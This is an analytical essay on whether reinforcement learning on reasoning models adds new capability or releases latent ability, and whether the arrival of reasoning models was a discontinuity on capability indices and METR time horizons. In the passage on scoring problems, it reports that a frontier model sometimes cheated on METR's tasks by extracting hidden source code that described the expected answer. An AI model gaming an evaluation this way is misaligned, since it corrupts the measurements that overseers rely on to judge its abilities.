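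Cai and colleagues then identified problems just beyond each model's reach and trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 selected problems before resuming reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, the share of problems solved within 256 tries was 9.8 percentage points above the base model's. About 60 worked solutions were enough to extend what the models could solve, but the new information came from the stronger model, and reinforcement learning made the models use it reliably.

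Rewarding rare successes can also teach a model to guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that models learn most from problems they sometimes solve. On very hard problems, the rare rewarded attempt may be a lucky guess, such as an answer of 40 to a geometry problem with no working. Training on such problems sometimes left the model worse than before, and leaving out the hardest ones gave better results than using the full set.

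### How far the experiments reach

The models in these studies are small, mostly between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Their training was also short. Yue and colleagues made 450 updates with 1,024 attempts each, about 460,000 attempts in all, while DeepSeek used about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Wang, Li and colleagues made only 100 updates.

The gains were correspondingly modest. Reinforcement learning took Qwen3-4B from 10% to 19% on the AIME in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whereas R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9%. An explanation of the first gain may not apply to the second. A direct test would compare R1-Zero with its own base model over hundreds of tries, but none of these studies does this.

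Mathematics benchmarks have a separate problem at large $k$, because a model can get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. To address this risk, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Their coding results are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

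Even a solution that passes a human check may be unsound. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's successful AIME solutions, and one of them, to a counting problem about a town's residents, reaches the correct answer of 73 only because two errors cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The formula is right, so the answer is not a pure guess, but a model that reasons like this has an unreliable version of the skill.

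The experiments also involve single answers to short problems. By 2026, developers were training models on software tasks with hundreds of actions, where small differences in reliability per action compound into much larger differences in overall success. A model that gets each of 249 actions right 95% of the time would complete all of them about once in 350,000 tries. At 99.5% per action, it would succeed 29% of the time. Agents can often repair their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller. But sampling from a base model is least likely to reproduce the gains from training on tasks like these. Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns could produce abilities that their experiments did not find.

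### What both sides accept

Supporters of both views now agree that RLVR depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues needed models that already knew the separate functions, and Wang, Li and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning creates capability, accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge. Both sides also agree that training makes models much more reliable on problems the base model sometimes solves, and that standard RLVR often makes answers less varied and can leave a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Neither side disputes that reinforcement learning gets no useful reward signal from a problem on which every attempt fails.

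Part of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as a new capability. If a model can perform each step of a chain but practically never completes the whole chain before training, Wang, Li and colleagues call the trained model's success a new capability, while others would call it a sharper version of an old one. The rest is a factual question about scale. Experiments on small models show that elicitation explains most of the gain from short training on ordinary mathematics, and that reinforcement learning can create capabilities in controlled tasks. They do not show how much of the largest reasoning models' gains comes from elicitation and how much from new capability.

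## Whether the jumps count as discontinuities

Testing whether the jumps were discontinuities requires a scale, an earlier trend, and a threshold for how far above that trend a gain must be to count as one.

### Counting a jump in years

One set of thresholds comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The researchers define a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. They call it moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the old rate, large if it is worth at least 100, and robust if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

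Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that, because of this subtraction, a century of normal progress that arrives all at once after a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity. The method also needs at least two earlier data points.

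High-temperature superconductors are a clear historical case of a discontinuity. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen beat the record by about 57 kelvin, or 140 years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts found only ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity, although its researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. The error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, did not meet even the ten-year threshold. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 met it either.

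### Level, slope and effect

People use "jump" for three different things. In a level jump, a new record lands far above the previous trend in one step. After a change of slope, progress is faster, even if no single step is unusually large. A sudden effect on the world is a rapid change in what people do, which may or may not follow from either of the first two.

The yttrium compound brought both a level jump and a change of slope, since the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The first jet-propelled car is closer to a pure change of slope. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour a year and then began rising by 164, though the car was not a ten-year jump. Penicillin shows that an important invention need not suddenly change the statistic people care about, because AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

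### How large a jump was o1?

The calculation for o1 uses the rate of progress before its release. Based on models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.34 points a year until April 2024. The table shows four gains divided by that rate, minus the time between the two releases. The scores come from the September 2026 version of the index.

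| New model | Earlier model | Gain (points) | Worth, at the old rate (years) | Time between releases (years) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| o1, December 2024 | o1-mini, the best earlier model | 6.0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best earlier model without reasoning training | 7.5 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
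| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o of May 2024, o1's likely starting point | 13.9 | 1.66 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

By AI Impacts' rules, which compare each record with the previous one, the first reasoning models were each about half a year ahead of the trend. The last row gives a bigger number because it measures OpenAI's gain over its own GPT-4o, which other companies' models had already passed. The old rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year, which would put the jump in the last row between 0.7 and 1.7 years.

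None of these figures is near ten years. At the old rate, ten years of progress is 83 index points, but the index rose only 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Even if that whole rise had happened in a single day, it would have been a jump of 4.4 years.

The departure from the trend is somewhat clearer than its size suggests. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and calculated a 90% range for the next one. When o1-mini was released in mid-September 2024, the range was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini was within it at 136.6. When o1 was released in mid-December, the top of the range was about 139, and o1 scored 142.7, which is higher than a model without reasoning training would plausibly have reached.

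The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, released 84 days apart, have scores on three scales. One of these scales, from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, applies METR's time-horizon method to WeirdML.

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Rate of progress used | o1-preview against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130.0 | 135.8 | 8.34 points a year | 5.5 months ahead |
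| METR time horizon (original tasks) | 19 minutes | 22 minutes | Doubling every 196 days | 1 month behind |
| WeirdML time horizon | 1.9 hours | 6.2 hours | Doubling every 4.8 months | 5.4 months ahead |

The two doubling times come from fits that include later models, so they only approximate the earlier rate. The WeirdML estimates also have wide intervals (1 to 3.5 hours for Claude, 4.2 to 10.5 for o1-preview). Even so, o1-preview was a modest jump on two scales and no jump on the third. The full version of o1 did only slightly better on METR's scale, where it was less than a month ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's October model.

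AI Impacts met the same problem with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, but the evidence on their cost-effectiveness is weak and does not clearly show an improvement over earlier explosives.

### A small step and a steeper line

Epoch AI's trend studies find more evidence for a change of slope than for a large level jump. Its April 2026 study fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

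A flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error on models released in the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out single observations changed the ranking, and ran the whole analysis on four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with all main releases from three developers.

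Across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study does not establish that the trend broke at a single moment. On WeirdML V2, one straight line predicted best.

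Epoch AI's later update, based on index data from 1 September 2026, puts the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-preview came out, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6. That step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The difference in slope adds nearly 8 points a year, so after about seven months it had added more to the gap than the initial step. Extending the line for the other models to June 2026 gives a gap of about 18 points, roughly three quarters of it from the steeper slope.

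This extension is speculative because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the older line has no data after February 2025. Nobody knows how fast models without reasoning training would have improved if developers had kept working mainly on them.

A possible second change of slope came later. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the increase to AI doing research, a different cause from a new training method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

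The public index gives a mixed picture of this period. The best score rose about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then about 18 a year until Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026. But no model had beaten that record by 1 September, when Epoch AI collected its data. Measured from October 2025 to that date, the rate is about 13.5 points a year.

### Time horizons with and without a chain of thought

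METR's trend also steepened. By its original estimates, the time horizon rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about every 198 days. In its updated test, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over all years, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

Part of this difference comes from the new version of the test. METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. As a result, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the long trend combines old measurements with new ones.

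ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, considered whether the much larger reinforcement learning runs of 2025 had produced a level jump. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been faster but had involved no very large jumps.

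METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

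In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff), the AI safety group Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Each model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, or chain of thought. The researchers then estimated how long a person would need for the questions that each model answers correctly half the time.

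For GPT-5.5, that time is about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, compared with 182 days for METR's original series, in which models can reason in writing. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 8 and the faster one by about 65. Ward and colleagues say the two series diverge after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

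If Ward and colleagues are right, what a network can do without writing anything down kept improving at much the same pace after reasoning models arrived, and the acceleration came from teaching models to use many steps. But the evidence for a difference in speed is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. The 95% interval for the 373-day estimate is 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182. The two series use different tasks, and for some benchmarks Ward and colleagues used a language model's estimate of how long people take. Forcing a model trained to reason at length to answer briefly may also make it look worse than it is.

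### Objections to the trend evidence

Scales of capability are partly conventional, so the size of a jump measured in years depends partly on the choice of scale. For two models released five days apart in November 2025, METR measured time horizons of 162 minutes (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) and 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5). If we expect the horizon to grow by a constant number of minutes each year, at the pace set by the GPT-4 versions of 2023, the difference equals about 26 years of progress and counts as a moderate discontinuity. If we expect it to double every 196 days, the difference equals about five months. The second assumption is far more sensible for this series, and AI Impacts also favours exponential trends in ambiguous cases, but whether the jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which assumption we use.

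Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from how task difficulty varies with length.

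Epoch AI's estimate that the break came in April 2024 is also based on only 17 record-setting models. A line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released any reasoning model. The same method finds a smaller acceleration in METR's horizons, about 40%, in October 2024.

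Two features of the study may have made the estimated date earlier. Epoch AI required the two line segments to meet, which rules out a level jump. If the true pattern was a step in September 2024, a continuous line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. The study's dataset also lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The newer index lists the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7, so the older study probably paired a September score with a May date.

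The doubling times are more stable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test this.

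Scoring has become a bigger problem at the frontier. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, which makes it very hard to identify a jump among the strongest models of mid-2026.

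Most of these measures also favour work that a program can check. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers targeted with reinforcement learning, and that progress on other work may have sped up less. METR's November update also suggests this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Those results show a gap in ability at one moment, so they can't show whether progress on such tasks changed speed in 2024.

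Years may be the wrong unit for measuring jumps in language models. AI Impacts chose its thresholds for trends that often ran for many decades, such as a warship series from 1637 to 1876. The ECI goes back only to the early 2020s, and developers now release models every few weeks. A gain equal to nine months of progress can make new products possible and still fall far short of the ten-year threshold.

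The share of all progress that came in one step is a measure that does not depend on years. The step between Epoch AI's two lines is about 13% of the rise in the index from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. In AI Impacts' trends, large and robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of all progress. The comparison is loose, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities and because the share for AI shrinks as models improve. But it suggests that the step to reasoning models was a substantial event in the short history of language models, which the count in years does not show.

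### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The same calculation yields little for the earlier jumps. In Epoch AI's extended index, InstructGPT scores 104.6, below the 109.0 of GLaM, a Google model from the month before, so it set no record and can't count as a discontinuity on this scale. We also can't use the index to measure how much InstructGPT gained over its own base model, because it has no score for GPT-3. Raters' strong preference for InstructGPT shows a clear level jump in how well a model follows requests, but there is no earlier series of such ratings from which to work out a normal yearly rate.

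GPT-3.5, which the index dates to March 2022, looks more like a jump. It scored 118.6, against 110.0 for the best earlier model, a gain that puts it about 11 months ahead of the trend. That is about as large as o1's gain over the best model without reasoning training. But OpenAI had almost certainly pretrained a new base model for GPT-3.5, so post-training can't account for the whole gain. The estimate is also very uncertain. The interval is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 94 to 127 for the earlier record, and the two record-setting models before GPT-3.5 came out less than seven weeks apart.

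The index has no entry for ChatGPT at launch. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, a year later, scores 117.2, slightly below the GPT-3.5 of March 2022. This agrees with the benchmark comparisons between ChatGPT and the models OpenAI was already selling, which found little change outside arithmetic. METR's series has even fewer entries for these years, with only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, a GPT-3.5 model at 36 seconds.

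ChatGPT suddenly increased the number of people using a language model. AI Impacts' method can't convert this increase into years of progress, because OpenAI published no earlier counts of ordinary users to draw a trend from. Comparing ChatGPT's growth with the early growth of other consumer products would give a number, but it would measure how quickly free websites spread, not how far language models had advanced.

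## The argument for delayed harvesting

On the capability index, the step to reasoning models was modest. One popular explanation is that developers had added little that was new. On this view, pretraining had built up an overhang, a stock of ability that nobody was using, and from 2022 onwards developers found ways to draw on it. The argument has four steps:

1. The ability was already in the base model.
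2. Bringing it out was cheap compared with pretraining.
3. Developers could therefore have brought it out earlier.
4. So the underlying trend is smooth, and only the release was uneven.

The three claims above are not enough to establish the conclusion. Pretraining could have built up latent capability in bursts, and its delayed use would look much the same. People who believe in a smooth trend therefore usually add a separate argument based on the steady growth of compute and investment.

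### Who makes the argument

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gives a general reason to expect smooth progress. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already change the economy a great deal. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Developers try to make their systems useful, so a helpful ability should appear in their designs as early as possible.

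He took a similar view of ChatGPT in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that ChatGPT mattered so much because people's ideas of what language models could do had fallen far behind the models, and that this gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He estimated that the ChatGPT launch shortened the time to advanced AI by one to four weeks. He also thought that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, because people would keep underestimating the models, and that the eventual change would then be more abrupt.

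In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closer to the four steps. He divides progress into three parts. Compute grows roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms add about the same again. The third part is "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious obstacles with RLHF, chain-of-thought prompts, tools and agent programs, which unlocks "latent capabilities". He thought GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed.

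Aschenbrenner's straight lines cover only compute and algorithms, though people often cite him for the view that progress in general follows straight lines. He gives no yearly rate for unhobbling, leaves it out of his main graph, and says it leads to "step-changes in usefulness". He therefore predicts a steady trend in base models, plus steps of unknown size from unhobbling.

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that reasoning models are continuous with earlier innovations. It meant that these models would not greatly change how developers divide compute between building models and serving users, and that they belong to a long series of methods that each let AI take on new tasks. Epoch AI does not claim that the ability was latent. It expects reinforcement learning to have much greater potential to take models beyond human performance than pretraining on human text does, which is hard to reconcile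 with the idea that post-training only releases what pretraining stored.

### Whether the ability was there

Experiments with small models suggest that most of the gain from short reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics came from ability the models already had, while some controlled tasks show new ability. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the latent-ability explanation. It applied the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero to ten open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On problems from two mathematics competitions, the trained version of one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base at every number of tries, up to 128 per problem. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, by contrast, the base models caught up with the trained models and overtook them.

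The choice of base model may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the kinds of reasoning in each model's answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models, which many other experiments use, often checked their work before any reinforcement learning. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with behaviours such as checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may add more when pretraining has not already produced these behaviours.

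Defenders of the latent-capability view can reply that the base model might catch up if it had several thousand tries instead of 128. Even then, an ability that takes thousands of tries to appear would be weak evidence that developers had merely left it unused.

### Whether releasing it was cheap

Releasing the latent capability took little compute. DeepSeek's reasoning training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and OpenAI's instruction tuning used a smaller share. Zeng and colleagues used only about 8,000 training problems for each model and the same training settings for all ten.

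Finding a recipe that works was harder. Zeng and colleagues report several ways to spoil the training:

- A strict reward for formatting, such as putting the answer in a box, discourages a weak base model from exploring and lowers the score it can reach.
- Training first on ordinary instruction-tuning examples raises scores quickly but leaves the model worse after reinforcement learning, because it explores less.
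- Problems that are too hard for the base model make the training fail.

The finding about instruction tuning helps explain the delay. Since InstructGPT, developers had usually tuned a model on examples before any reinforcement learning. A team that did this in 2022 could have seen a disappointing result and concluded that reinforcement learning would do little to improve reasoning.

RLHF also took years to develop. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, when most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but the team did not finish its first such project until 2019. InstructGPT reached customers in January 2022. The computing cost of the final training run includes none of this earlier work.

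Defenders can fairly answer that research costs are irrelevant to where the ability came from, but they matter to whether it could have come out sooner. The number of methods that would have worked matters to that too. In the comments on his post, Christiano argued that ordinary training on good dialogues would have made ChatGPT about as successful as RLHF did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed because he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over bad behaviour, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

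Habryka's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which he considered economically unviable because of its hostile replies. His belief that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF came from an outsider's guess. If Christiano is right, developers had several easy ways to make a usable chatbot, and one would soon have worked, whereas if Habryka is right, the timing depended much more on a single line of research.

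### Whether it could have come earlier

Researchers can test this claim by applying recent training methods to older or weaker base models. If the ability was already latent, the gains should appear in those models too. The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results, listing the weakest base model on MATH-500 first. Each cell shows the percentage correct before and after reinforcement learning, and the AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts.

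| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 (2023) | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B (2024) | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (2025) | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
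| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (2024) | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (2024) | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The results on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, support the argument well. The oldest model, Mistral-7B, rose from 21% to 75%, so this 2023 base model had a great deal of unused ability.

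On the AIME, by contrast, all four models that began below 20% on MATH-500 stayed below 1%, and all six that began at about 30% or higher gained at least four points. This recipe does seem to need a minimum base quality to improve scores on this test. The table can't show whether the threshold is sharp, because no model started between 19% and 30%.

Size does not explain the pattern, since Qwen2.5-1.5B ended far ahead of three models with around five times as many parameters. Zeng and colleagues say that Qwen2.5's pretraining used a lot of synthetic data, meaning text written by models, and that this gave the base models some skill at following instructions and reviewing their own work. If so, later base models had partly absorbed the results of earlier post-training, and that part of their capability was not available to harvest earlier.

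The minimum may also depend on the training recipe. Mistral-7B began to write incoherent text in a mixture of languages, a sign that its training had gone wrong. Zeng and colleagues trained only on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and longer or better-graded training might have improved the weak models further. Cai and colleagues used about 60 worked solutions from a stronger model to extend what small models could solve, but in 2022 no stronger model was available to write them.

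Earlier methods also needed a capable base model. Step-by-step prompts did not help the smallest PaLM, and instruction tuning made FLAN's smaller versions worse at unseen tasks. Christiano recalls trying RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, before the transformer design that modern models use, and finding the prototype too unpromising to scale up. He had also expected more advanced forms of human feedback to start working on "curie", one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and says he was wrong by roughly two orders of magnitude.

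For OpenAI's models, the best evidence is the loss curve, which was almost flat from GPT-4, released 18 months before o1, to GPT-5.2. If the loss is a fair guide, OpenAI had a base model good enough for reasoning training by early 2023 at the latest, and the avoidable delay was about a year and a half. The delay may have been shorter, because base models with equal loss can respond differently to reinforcement learning. Applying the 2024 training method to the original GPT-4 base would settle the question, but outsiders don't have access to that model.

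### From smooth inputs to smooth capability

The claim that developers left easy gains unused for a long time is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for expecting smooth progress. Christiano's argument assumes that people look hard for valuable improvements and find them quickly, which should keep a large stock of easy gains from building up. If such a stock did build up, people were not looking hard enough, and their investment is a poor reason to expect smooth progress.

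Christiano has a partial answer. In a series of written conversations in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that giant jumps should be rare in fields where many people are working and progress is steady, and more common in neglected fields. He counted language modelling in 2021 as a small field, three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry. By this test, reinforcement learning for reasoning was neglected before o1, since developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all post-training. His rule allows for the jump, but it gives no reason to think the underlying trend was smooth. It predicts that jumps will shrink as spending rises.

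Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because he thinks a better method found late can produce a break even when investors behave sensibly. Suppose an economy rewarded only running speed. Investors would fund faster cheetahs and ignore early humans, who ran more slowly. Humans would overtake cheetahs only after they had enough general intelligence to build machines, and nobody could have predicted this from records of running speed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar point about horses. Breeders had made them considerably faster since the mid-1800s, but a forecast of transport based on that improvement would have missed the car. Another commenter thought that discovering a faster method after a slower one was enough for a discontinuity, because the rate of progress breaks when people switch.

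Christiano agreed that people often switch to a method that improves faster. But he said that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, just as there were many bad cars before there were good ones. Performance therefore doesn't jump when the new method catches up, but it grows faster from then on. His critic replied that this makes a rapid change more likely, because few people invest in a method while it is worse, so many easy gains remain when they switch.

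The history of reasoning models partly supports each view. Precursors such as STaR existed from 2022 and attracted little investment, as the critic would expect. When o1 arrived, the index rose by a small step and then climbed much faster, roughly the pattern Christiano describes. He guessed that about 10% of progress on well-studied algorithms comes from big jumps. The step to reasoning models accounts for about 13% of the index's rise since GPT-4, which is close to his guess, though he was talking about problems such as optimisation, not AI models.

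The faster improvement is a problem for the idea that hidden ability grew steadily and only its release was uneven. Suppose hidden ability rises by 8 points a year and usable capability lags 20 points behind it. If a new method closes the gap at once, usable capability jumps by 20 points and then rises by 8 a year again. If closing the gap takes two years, usable capability rises by 18 points a year until the gap is closed, then by 8. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as the older trend for about two years. A single quick release cannot produce that pattern. Either developers were still drawing on a large stock of hidden ability, or the new method was adding ability of its own.

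The inputs were also less smooth than the argument assumes. By the estimates Aschenbrenner uses, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, 75 times as much. At his trend of half an order of magnitude a year, that increase should have taken nearly four years, but OpenAI made it in little more than one. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a compute overhang, because OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to filling a whole data centre. OpenAI's pretraining loss, the most direct public measure of its base models, also changed pace in early 2026, so the stock of latent capability did not grow along a single straight line by that measure.

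Even a perfectly smooth input can give an abrupt output. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron causes a certain average number of new ones. Call this number $k$. After $n$ generations, a starting population has multiplied by

$$k^n$$

After 10,000 generations, the population is about 0.005% of its original size if $k = 0.999$, and about 22,000 times its original size if $k = 1.001$. However slowly an engineer raised $k$ from one value to the other, the reaction would still go from dying out to running away. Small gains in reliability at each step of a long chain of reasoning have a similar but milder effect.

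Yudkowsky also complains that people can always point afterwards to some part of a process that was continuous. This is a fair warning about delayed harvesting, because after any jump someone can propose a hidden quantity that had been rising smoothly all along. The proposal is informative only if we can measure the quantity independently of the jump or use it to help predict the next one.

### A smooth hidden quantity is not a forecast

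Even if pretraining built up ability at a steady rate, nobody could use that rate to predict what users would be able to do next year. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), all at Anthropic, describe large models as combining a predictable loss across a broad range of text with unpredictable specific capabilities. Anthropic's summary of their work says that overall performance follows a trend in training resources.

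When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He had made a related point to Christiano in 2021, saying that one can learn almost nothing about how far ahead GPT-3 was from the percentage fall in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He preferred to ask how much more data or compute the older method would need to catch up, which is close to a compute-equivalent gain.

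Outsiders could not have followed the remark literally, because OpenAI had kept those figures private, but people had tried with other figures. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden fitted a trend between GPT-3's loss and its accuracy on benchmarks in 11 categories of task. He then used published scaling laws, which relate loss to size, data and compute, to estimate the loss of larger models and, from that, their likely scores. He used loss rather than size because OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens. That amount was inefficient for most of them, so a trend based on size alone would have been misleading.

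Finnveden's method forecasts what a base model will do with a few worked examples in the prompt. It doesn't account for any later techniques that get more out of the model, so even an accurate version could not have predicted the difference between GPT-4o and o1, which have the same pretraining loss. Usable capability depends on both the base model and the methods for bringing out or extending its ability.

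Forecasters have also been wrong when they had much more information than the loss. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the MATH benchmark, released in 2021. The best models solved about 5% of its problems, and its creators expected that further progress would probably need new algorithms as well as larger models. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. The score turned out to be about 50%, far above even the top of their range. Google's Minerva reached it by adding fine-tuning, step-by-step working and voting among its answers to a large base model. The creators were partly right that new methods were needed, but the methods were simple and arrived within a year.

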